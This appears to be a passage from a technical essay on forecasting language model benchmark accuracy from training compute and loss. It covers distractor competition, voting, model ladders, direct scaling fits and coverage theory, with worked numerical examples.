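
Measuring 99 percent reliability directly would be better, but METR's suite is too small for that. An agent with a 1 percent failure rate can easily complete 100 independent attempts without failing. Repeating the same few short tasks would not solve the problem, since repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. If the scoring program rejected correct answers on just 2 percent of the tasks, even a perfect agent would score below 99 percent.

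The horizon for a mixed suite may also be wrong for a particular user. In the example with two kinds of task, the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes for the mixture, 5 hours for the easy tasks and 19 minutes for the hard ones. Zhao reports that when Jonas Moss allowed for differences in difficulty among METR tasks of the same length, the 80% horizon for a typical task differed from the horizon for the average over all tasks by about a factor of ten. A company that uses an agent for one kind of work would learn more from testing it on a few dozen varied examples of that work than from a more precise curve for the whole suite.

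## How wrong answer options make accuracy hard to predict

Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a four-option question. Whether it gets the question right depends on how the remaining 0.6 is split among the wrong options, which researchers call distractors. If each of the three distractors has a probability of 0.2, the correct option is the most probable and the model is right. If one distractor has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each, the model is wrong. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

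A model can start getting a question wrong as it becomes better at predicting the correct answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30, one distractor 0.25, and the other two 0.225 each. A larger model gives the correct option 0.40, the first distractor 0.45, and the others 0.075 each. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but the larger model picks the first distractor, while the small model picked the correct option.

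Wrong answer options make accuracy hard to predict even when the answer is a single letter, so the problem doesn't depend on length. The 2023 "Mirage" paper explained sudden jumps in accuracy by a different problem, the exact matching of long answers. But wrong options can also affect long outputs, because greedy decoding compares the right token with the alternatives at every position.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

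In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps by which a benchmark turns a model's probabilities into a score, to find where the smooth relationship between training computation and loss breaks down.

The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option on one particular question, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. Write $p(c)$ for the probability of the correct option $c$ among everything the model could write. Then

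$$p(c) = \exp\big(\ln p(c)\big).$$

This step loses no information, because taking the logarithm reverses it. It also keeps models in the same order, so it can't change a rank correlation.

The next step ignores everything the model could write except the $K$ listed options, and divides by their total probability:

$$s(c) = \frac{p(c)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(i)}.$$

The result is the correct option's share of the total probability of the listed options. This is the first step that uses the wrong options' probabilities. It also discards how large the probabilities are overall, since multiplying them all by 100 would leave every share the same.

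Finally, the benchmark marks the question right or wrong:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(c) > s(i) \text{ for every distractor } i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This step depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options, and it ignores how far the top option leads. A lead of 0.41 to 0.40 counts the same as a lead of 0.97 to 0.01.

The table shows these steps for one invented question. The small model assigns the three distractors probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0006 and 0.0004, and the large model assigns them 0.0240, 0.0040 and 0.0020. These probabilities are small because the options are phrases, and a model could write many other things at that point.

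| Measure for the correct option | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −6.2 | −3.9 |
| Probability among all text | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Share among the listed options | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The correct option becomes ten times as probable, but its share of the probability on the list falls because the distractors gain even more.

If the correct option's share is above one half, the model is right, because no distractor can have more. On a four-option question, the model is wrong if that share is below one quarter, because some distractor then has more than a quarter. Between these limits, the share alone does not determine whether the model is right. On a two-option question, both limits are one half, so the share is enough to tell.

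### Five model families and twelve benchmarks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on five families of openly available models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. The largest model has 13 billion parameters. Some families include models of different sizes, while others consist of copies that the developers saved during training. The twelve multiple-choice benchmarks included MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a harder part called ARC Challenge.

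They estimated the computation used to train each model as six operations per parameter per training token. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this comes to about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. For each question, they then calculated the correlation between score and computation across a model family. A correlation of 1 means every increase in computation came with a higher score. Each benchmark therefore had a distribution of correlations, one per question, instead of a single average.

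For every model family examined, the correlation on ARC Challenge between computation and the log-likelihood of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the resulting probabilities to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

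The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The researchers ranked the measures from most to least correlated with computation: log-likelihood, probability among all text, share among the options, Brier score and accuracy. This order held for at least 82.4 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic for the distribution with the Pearson correlation, 85.6 percent with Spearman's and 90.4 percent with Kendall's.

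The drop from 90 to 40 percent is the best evidence that distractors matter, because both measures are continuous and only the second depends on the distractors. The further drop for accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model's score on a question is either 0 or 1 and so cannot rise steadily with size. For example, if the smallest of eight models in a family gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right, the correlation between the models' rank in size and their accuracy is only 0.58, even though no larger model does worse than a smaller one. Some of the further drop would therefore occur even if the distractors' effect were predictable.

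Correlations are also a poor measure of the size of forecasting errors. A question whose score falls steadily as models grow is easy to predict but would not count among the 40 percent. One of the four summary statistics allows for this by treating both consistent declines and consistent rises as orderly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether small models' results could have predicted those of larger models.

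### Why the Brier score does not help

If marking answers right or wrong were the main problem, a continuous score should solve it. The Brier score is a natural candidate, since it smoothed out some apparent jumps in earlier work. For one question it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \big(1 - s(c)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq c} s(i)^2,$$

where lower is better. In the opening example, the correct option has a probability of 0.4 in both cases, but the Brier score is 0.48 when the distractors share the rest equally and 0.62 when one of them has 0.5.

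Schaeffer and colleagues found that Brier scores were no more closely related to computation than the shares were, and often slightly less. This is because the Brier score is calculated from the shares, so it includes all the fluctuations of the distractors and cannot recover the original probability of the correct option. Its curve can therefore be hard to extrapolate even when it has no jumps.

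The Brier score can also move in the opposite direction from accuracy. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of the main distractor rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the score improves from 0.65 to 0.57, even though the model now answers incorrectly. This is acceptable if the aim is to reward better probabilities, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how many questions a future model will get right.

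### Why the fluctuations do not average out

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, so one might expect random changes in the distractors to cancel. They would cancel if accuracy depended on the average probability of the distractors. But a question is right or wrong according to its own margin,

$$m = \ln p(c) - \max_{i \neq c} \ln p(i),$$

and benchmark accuracy is the proportion of questions with a margin above zero.

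Suppose that the correct option has a probability of 0.40 on each of 1,000 questions and the strongest distractor has 0.35. The model gets every question right. If the distractor's probability is instead 0.45 on half the questions and 0.25 on the other half, with the remaining options making up the difference, its average is still 0.35, but accuracy falls to 50 percent. If the distractor averaged 0.45, the same variation would raise accuracy from zero to 50 percent. The average probabilities therefore don't determine accuracy, or even whether more variation would raise or lower it.

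A large benchmark still removes some randomness. If chance decided which distractors rose and which fell, the score in this example would be close to 50 percent every time. A forecaster who knew how widely the margins vary could predict the score without knowing which questions the model would miss. This may be why two 2024 studies cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, one by Owen and one by Gadre and colleagues, found that scores combined over many tasks were easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Such forecasts would work only as long as the distribution of margins changed smoothly as models grew.

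### Why right and wrong options can gain together

A better model can give more probability to wrong answers as well as to the right one. The listed options usually have only a small part of the total probability, so they can all gain at the expense of other text. For example, a weak model that has to continue "The capital of Australia is" may give much of its probability to words such as "a" or "located". As it improves, it learns that the name of an Australian city is likely to come next, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" both become more probable. It may learn to favor the right city only later.

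Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on several benchmarks, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together, and both usually increased with computation. But among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the incorrect options varied by several orders of magnitude.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that models learn what kind of answer to give before they learn which answer is right. They trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on each of 25 collections of text, then tested which measurements on small models best predicted the collections that would produce the most accurate 1-billion-parameter models.

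At small scales, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, were each at least as good a guide as any other measure in most cases. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high total may show that a model has seen text from the subject area. When the small experiments used at least a tenth of the full training computation, measures that penalize probability on wrong answers tended to become better guides than these two, which grew less reliable on some tasks. Wrong options therefore seem to matter more as models approach the size where they can tell the options apart.

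Increasing the total probability of the options does not always make a model more accurate. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) raised the total by including the options in the prompt, which shows the model what an acceptable answer looks like. The total rose substantially, but some models trained only to predict text, including a GPT-3 model called curie and Meta's OPT 30B, became much less accurate. They were more likely to choose something from the list, but this did not help them choose the right option.

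### Scaling laws for each wrong option

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers could fit a separate curve for every option of every question, showing how its log-probability changes with computation. A forecaster would extend the curves to the size of a planned model and see which option had the highest log-probability. This would also predict when a model's answer would switch from wrong to right.

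Suppose that $x$ counts tenfold increases in computation, and that

$$\ln p(c) = -2.0 + 0.3x, \qquad \ln p(d) = -1.6 + 0.1x,$$

where $d$ is the strongest distractor. The distractor starts ahead, but the correct option gains faster and catches up at $x = 2$, after a hundredfold increase in computation. If the forecast for the distractor is wrong by only 0.2 nats, the curves cross after a tenfold or a thousandfold increase instead. When the two options gain at similar rates, the crossing point is even less certain, because a small error in either curve moves it further.

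An error of 0.2 nats would be very good for a single option on a single question. Schaeffer and colleagues observed a spread of several orders of magnitude, each equal to 2.3 nats. They considered it unclear whether such curves could be fitted and extended accurately, and left the question to future work.

No published work seems to have tested scaling laws for individual wrong options yet. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) comes fairly close, because it models how accuracy and the probability of the correct option change with scale while allowing for differences between questions. But it doesn't fit a curve for each wrong option, so it cannot show which of them a future model will be most likely to choose.

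*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compares the correct option with each rival, but it varies the number of options, not the training computation. It examines a small model that reads a question with its options and assigns each option a probability. The odds of a right answer were inversely proportional to $(K-1)$ raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88, where $K$ is the number of options. At a power of 0.8, a model that is right 90 percent of the time with two options would be right 79 percent of the time with four and 51 percent with 16.

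Adding options also changed the relative scores of those already on the list. Each time the list doubled in length, the gap between the correct option and a given distractor shifted by 0.24 to 2.07 nats in favour of the correct option. A curve fitted to a distractor on a four-option test might therefore not apply to the same distractor on a longer list, which would be a problem for per-option scaling laws whenever the model sees the options before it answers.

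Other research suggests that models' choices among distractors are at least partly predictable. If models chose among wrong options at random, two models that both missed a four-option question would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they agree substantially more often, and that more accurate models agree more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models improve. A forecaster might therefore learn from existing models which distractor a new model is most likely to choose. But the forecaster still wouldn't know how strongly the new model will favor that distractor, which determines whether it answers correctly.

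### Results for newer models

All the models in the 2024 study are small and old by current standards. Today's best models get nearly everything right on many four-option tests, but a longer list of options can still reveal differences. In one comparison in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.98 percent with four options and 98.98 percent with 100, so its error rate rose from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100.

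Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, studied 18 reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. Loss on ordinary web text poorly predicted the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.36. They then had each model read solutions written by stronger models and recorded its probabilities for every token. Combining these measurements raised the rank correlation to 0.81.

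Patel and colleagues combined 80 measurements, some of which directly capture competition from wrong tokens, such as the gap between the most probable token and the solution's token. The measurement their method chose most often was how frequently the solution's token was the most probable one, with extra weight on rare tokens. This also depends on whether a wrong token has a higher probability. The results are therefore consistent with competition between tokens mattering in newer models, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

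### Answers without a list of options

When a model writes its own answer, any other string can compete with the right one, including a different wording of it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" may mean the same thing in a given context but still split the probability. A wrong answer with only one usual wording could then be more probable than either wording of the right one.

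Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when alternative wordings of an answer can change a model's choice in a multiple-choice test. In their example, somebody wants to sit in water, and the options are a whirlpool bath and a puddle. If the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other strings together have at most 0.10. Even if all of these strings meant "puddle", the total for that answer would be only 0.45, so the model's choice would not change. Alternative wordings cannot change the result if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In free writing, far more strings are possible, and nobody can list all those with the same meaning.

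If a model samples one answer at a temperature of 1 and all right answers together have a probability of 0.4, it is right 40 percent of the time, however the remaining probability is split among the wrong answers. The split affects accuracy when the system favours the most common answer. A popular method called self-consistency does this by having the model answer the same question many times and returning the answer that occurs most often.

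Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show how much the outcome of a vote then depends on the wrong answers. They consider a pool of 20 answers to one question, eight of which are right. A vote among nine answers drawn from this pool gives the following results.

| The 12 wrong answers | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| All the same | 20.5% |
| Divided equally among three answers | 70% |
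| All different | 97.8% |

The middle row, calculated here with their method, is the best possible result on a four-option question, which has only three wrong answers. In all three cases, a single answer is right 40 percent of the time, and a record of only which answers were right would be identical. Voting halves accuracy when the wrong answers agree and more than doubles it when they differ.

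As the number of votes grows, the result converges to the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this and calls the resulting limit on accuracy the modal ceiling. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If there are $A$ possible answers and the most common one leads the next by a probability of $\gamma$, then $n$ independent votes return it with probability at least

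$$1 - (A-1)\exp(-n\gamma^2/2).$$

In the opening example, one distractor has probability 0.5 and the correct option has 0.4, so the distractor leads by 0.1. For that lead, the formula guarantees that 819 votes would return the wrong answer at least 95 percent of the time. The bound is conservative, so far fewer votes would usually be enough.

This problem also occurs in practice. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined. The study could not identify those problems in advance from a few samples, using either how much the answers agreed or how uncertain the model was about individual tokens. Answers can agree strongly either because the model usually gets the answer right or because most of its mistakes are the same wrong option.

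How this changes as models grow is less clear. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests, as one possible interpretation of voting results, that larger models may have stronger preferences among wrong answers as well as more confidence in right ones. If so, voting would help larger models more on questions where the right answer is the most common one, but they would also return a wrong answer more consistently on the rest.

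Combining different models does not necessarily solve the problem either, because they tend to choose the same wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since users may not know in advance which model is best.

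With a reliable checker, wrong answers no longer compete with the right one, because the system can keep trying until it gets a right answer. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits curves to the chance that at least one of several attempts at a GSM8K math problem is right. The curves followed the overall trend reasonably well, but when the study used model size and training data as separate inputs, the errors were comparatively large for the model trained with the most computation. Removing competition from wrong answers therefore does not make every forecast accurate.

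## Predicting task accuracy from loss

Before paying for a large training run, developers want to know the model's score on a whole benchmark, but they rarely need to know which questions it will miss. A common method uses small models to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers, then converts that loss into an accuracy.

### The two-step forecast

The forecaster trains several small models and measures each one's average loss $L$ on the benchmark's correct answers. A power law with a floor describes how this loss falls as training computation $C$ grows:

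$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

An S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, then relates accuracy to loss:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+\exp(k(L-L_0))}.$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy from guessing, $a+b$ is the highest possible accuracy, $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

This example uses an invented benchmark with four options per question. The floor $E$ is 0.4 nats per token. The rest of the loss is 0.8 nats at $10^{20}$ operations and halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. In the accuracy curve, $b$ is 0.25, $a$ is 0.75, $k$ is 10 and $L_0$ is 0.8. The last column shows the forecast if the predicted loss is 0.05 nats too high.

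| Training computation | Loss | Accuracy | Forecast with the loss 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ operations | 1.20 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.80 | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.60 | 91.1% | 86.3% |

The same error in the loss changes accuracy by half a percentage point at the bottom of the curve and by nine points in the middle. At the steepest point, each hundredth of a nat changes accuracy by about 1.9 points.

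The accuracy curve can also be wrong. If the forecaster has no model trained with more than $10^{20}$ operations, all the measured accuracies are close to 25 percent and give little information about where the steep part begins. If $L_0$ were 0.7 instead of 0.8, accuracy at $10^{20}$ operations would be less than a point lower, at 25.5 percent, but accuracy at $10^{22}$ operations would be 45 percent instead of 62.5 percent.

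### Forecasts from GPT-4 to model ladders

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast that skipped the loss. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It fitted

$$-\,\text{mean of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \frac{\alpha}{C^{k}},$$

where the mean runs over problems and $\alpha$ and $k$ are new constants. This has the form one would expect if a program had to match a single right answer and the loss on that answer followed a power law, because the negative logarithm of the success rate is then the total loss.

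OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It described its prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate and those for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It didn't report the size of the errors. The mean logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the usual score, which is the average pass rate. For two problems with pass rates of 90 and 0.1 percent, the mean logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3 percent, while the average is 45 percent.

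*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta used small models to relate the loss on correct answers to computation, then added the older and larger Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid. The Llama 2 models help locate the steep part of the curve, but they were trained on a different mixture of data and used a different tokenizer. The method therefore assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both families. Meta demonstrated the method on ARC Challenge, which is little evidence that it works on other benchmarks.

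Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted an average over 17 tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and related the average error rate to the loss on general text by

$$\text{error rate} = \epsilon - k\exp(-\gamma L),$$

with $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ as fitted constants. Using a twentieth of the computation, they predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05 percent of its true value when the training text was a collection called RedPajama. On the other two collections, the forecasts were off by 0.14 and 2.94 percent. The spread suggests that the best figure owes something to luck.

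Forecasts for single tasks were much worse than forecasts for the average. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses how a description of an everyday scene continues, the predicted error rate was off by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training text. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, which would explain the difference. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* likewise found that overall scores were moderately predictable from computation and single tasks less so.

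Gadre and colleagues' result also depended on including one fairly large model in the accuracy fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error of the best forecast rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicts accuracy on individual tasks. It uses a model ladder, which is a series of small models that share the large model's architecture and training data. The ladder had models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. Training all 16 models took less than 1 percent of the computation used for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models whose scores the ladder was meant to predict. The researchers fitted loss as a function of model size and amount of data separately, as in the Chinchilla formula. To fit the sigmoid, they also used copies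 of the models saved during training, which gave them about 1,400 points per task.

The forecasts for both large models came within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four of eight multiple-choice tasks. Over all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one. The table shows relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model on five of the tasks.

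| Benchmark | Error in the predicted loss | Error in the predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% |

On ARC Challenge, the error in predicted accuracy was more than double the error in predicted loss. CommonsenseQA had a larger loss error, but its accuracy error was smaller than its loss error. The loss forecast for OpenBookQA was good, so most of the error in its predicted accuracy must come from the curve that maps loss to accuracy.

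Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasters can partly anticipate such failures. The more a small model's loss on a task fluctuated over its last ten saved copies, the larger the error in predicted accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. The researchers had already excluded BoolQ and Winogrande because results on those tasks were too noisy.

For the MMLU forecast, Bhagia and colleagues had the models score the text of each option separately, without seeing the other options. In the more familiar format, a model reads all the options and answers with a letter, which models learn to do only at several billion parameters. A ladder that stops at 1.3 billion parameters therefore cannot forecast that score in the same way.

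### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre's team had tested. They counted a task as predictable if performance improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) met this standard. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

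Gadre's team had chosen its 17 tasks because at least one small model did clearly better than guessing on them. This excluded many tasks with nothing yet to extrapolate, but it kept at least one irregular task, CommonsenseQA, whose scores rose and fell as the loss decreased.

The share of tasks that could ever be forecast may differ from 39 percent. A task that stays flat and then improves counts as irregular here, although an S-shaped curve might describe it well if some of the models had reached the steep part. The figure also comes from one set of fairly small models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might overcome the difficulties.

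Comparing Gadre's results with those from Magnusson's models shows that the relationship between loss and accuracy can depend on the set-up. The two projects shared ten tasks, and three gave different trends. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve with Magnusson's models. BoolQ showed no trend with those models because they covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's data. The projects also differed in details such as the number of answer options.

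### Direct fits and newer methods

If errors in the loss carry over into accuracy, a forecaster might do better to leave the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to computation:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Under this law, each increase in computation that halves $-\log Q$ replaces the accuracy $Q$ with its square root, so an accuracy of 25 percent rises to 50, then 71, then 84 percent.

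The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the curves to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as many. In their comparison of methods, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0 percent, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the gap to errors that compound from one fit to the next.

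The paper's breakdown by benchmark gives a higher average error for the direct law, 4.7 percent, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The errors were largest on tasks that require longer answers, at 9.7 percent on the GSM8K word problems and 13.4 percent on LBPP, a programming test.

Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. They used a different formula and extrapolated much further, to targets that took roughly 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest model on the ladder. The two results are compatible, but they don't show which method is better for extrapolating to 100 times as much computation.

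Krajewski's team also found that the direct law works only above a minimum scale, which differs from task to task. They excluded runs whose accuracy was within five points of guessing. The law depends on the training data too. When they replaced their mixture with plain web text, the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code.

Work from 2026 keeps the intermediate step but replaces average loss with more detailed measurements. Patel and colleagues, whose token measurements ranked reasoning models better than loss did, also used them to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation. On ARC Challenge, their best measurement had a typical error of 2 percentage points, compared with 13 when forecasting through loss and 7 when forecasting directly from computation. Forecasting through loss did best on ARC Easy, so a forecaster would need some way to know in advance which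 measurement suits a task.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict later accuracy from earlier results and the losses on individual tokens, instead of using a fixed formula. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were on average 44 percent better than those of S-shaped curves fitted to the average loss. The gain is consistent with the idea that averaging discards useful information, though the more flexible fitting method may account for part of it.

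### Equal loss and unequal ability

Any forecast of accuracy from loss assumes that two models with the same loss will have about the same accuracy. This need not be true, because the loss is an average. One model may predict prose slightly better than the other and mathematics much worse.

Differences in training data easily produce such cases. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained on different text with the same amount of computation can perform differently on the same task. Lourie and colleagues found that even the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another web collection, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.

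Even among models trained on the same data, loss may not be enough to predict task accuracy. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared how well models with the same pre-training loss did on later tasks. Models kept improving on these tasks with further training after their loss had stopped falling. Ordinary training gave better models than an adversarial method that reached the same loss, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The paper concludes that many settings of a network's parameters have nearly the same loss, and that the training method determines which one the network reaches.

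The result for model size seems to contradict Du's team, who found that models with equal loss performed about equally well whatever their size. This may be because the 2022 effects were strongest near the lowest attainable loss, where models' losses barely differ. Large language models trained once through a huge corpus usually don't get that close to the minimum. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in 2025 work cited by *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), also found that loss corresponded to ability across changes of size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. Loss is therefore a fairly good basis for predicting accuracy when a developer extends one ladder on one data mixture, but not when someone compares models from different companies.

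### The coverage principle

Two models can also have equal loss but respond differently to repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues proposed a coverage profile, $\text{Cov}_N$, that captures this difference. It is the probability that an answer drawn from the source is at least $N$ times as likely under the source as under the model. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the model seldom underestimates a source answer's probability by a factor of $N$ or more. About $N$ draws should then usually be enough to find a comparable answer.

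Suppose every question has one right answer, the source always gives it, and a perfect checker picks it out whenever the model produces it. Both models below have an average loss of 5 nats per answer, all of which is reducible in this example.

| Model | $\text{Cov}_{1000}$ | Success with one draw | Success with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats on every answer | 0 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 100 nats on 5 percent of answers, none on the rest | 5% | 95% | 95% |

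The model in the lower row is far better with a single draw and slightly worse with 1,000 draws, but cross-entropy does not distinguish the two models. Chen and colleagues prove that a divergence of $D$ implies that $\text{Cov}_N$ is at most $D/(\ln N - 1)$. For 5 nats and 1,000 draws this bound is 85 percent, which holds for both models but is too loose to be of much use to a developer.

Coverage probably matters for further training for the same reason. If a right answer has a probability of exp(−100), the model will never produce it during reinforcement learning, so training can't reward it. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a system keeps the best of many draws. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage seems to be necessary.

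Their main theorem concerns how quickly ordinary next-token training achieves good coverage. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source exactly, and that training finds the setting under which the $n$ training examples are most probable. With high probability, up to constant factors and small corrections,

$$\text{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{\text{fine complexity}}{n} + \frac{\text{coarse complexity}}{n}.$$

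Both complexities measure how many different models the parameters can produce. The fine one counts even small differences in the log-probability of an answer, while the coarse one ignores differences much smaller than $\ln N$. More examples and more draws therefore both improve coverage. Going from 8 draws to 64 halves the factor $1/\ln N$. The length of the answer does not appear directly in the bound, but it can affect the complexities. By contrast, Chen and colleagues construct a simple class of models in which the divergence grows in proportion to length.

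The logarithm in the training loss explains much of this. When a model gives a training answer a probability $N$ times too low, its loss on that answer is $\ln N$ nats higher than the source's. A model that did this often would fit the training examples badly, so training would not select it. But the model can still fail on answers too rare to appear in the data. If an answer occurs once in 1,000 cases and is absent from 500 training examples, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The model's divergence from the source is then infinite, even though it fails to cover only 0.1 percent of cases.

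Length can still matter under the theorem. For one large class of simplified language models, the bound depends on how much the source's choices vary over a whole answer. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an effective length that counts mainly the pivotal tokens, which are the ones the preceding text leaves uncertain. If longer answers contain more pivotal tokens, training requires more data. Chen and colleagues also prove that coverage can worsen in proportion to length under standard stochastic gradient descent, and that rescaling the updates removes this dependence in their simplified models.

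Like the divergence, coverage depends on the source's unknown probabilities, so a developer cannot measure it directly. Chen and colleagues propose choosing among saved copies of a model with a tournament that compares the probabilities the copies give to the same answers. In their graph-reasoning experiment, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The copies chosen by tournament solved more problems with repeated draws than the copy with the lowest divergence.

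### Limits for long answers and agents

When every token of an answer must be right, an error in the predicted loss changes the predicted success rate more as the answer gets longer. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of their largest models to within 0.7 percent, which would be 0.014 nats per token at a loss of 2 nats. An error of this size in the loss on the answer changes the predicted success rate by about 7 percent for a five-token answer and by a factor of about 1,100 for a 500-token answer. Their formula for the error rate can represent this effect, since exact matching is the special case in which $\epsilon$ and $k$ are 1 and $\gamma$ is the number of tokens.

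Wrong options limit forecasts even for one-letter answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the right option does not determine which option the model ranks highest. Adding the wrong options to the loss has not solved this problem. When Bhagia and colleagues tried it, their forecast errors fell by almost half on ARC Easy but rose from about 1 percent to 18 and 20 percent on MMLU. Their original MMLU forecast was accurate, which suggests that the effects of wrong options can still change smoothly over a whole benchmark, at least within one family of models.

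No published work seems to have forecast success on long agent tasks from pre-training loss. The forecasts described here cover only word problems and short programs. Researchers have instead predicted agents' scores from the same models' results on simpler benchmarks, and have forecast METR's time horizons by extending the trend in earlier ones.

A forecast from loss would also have to account for what happens after pre-training. Gadre's and Krajewski's teams both left later training out of their experiments, yet reinforcement learning can change how well a model reasons and corrects its mistakes. An agent's success also depends on its tools and how many attempts it gets. A developer could fit a separate curve for each of these factors, but each fit would add error to the forecast.
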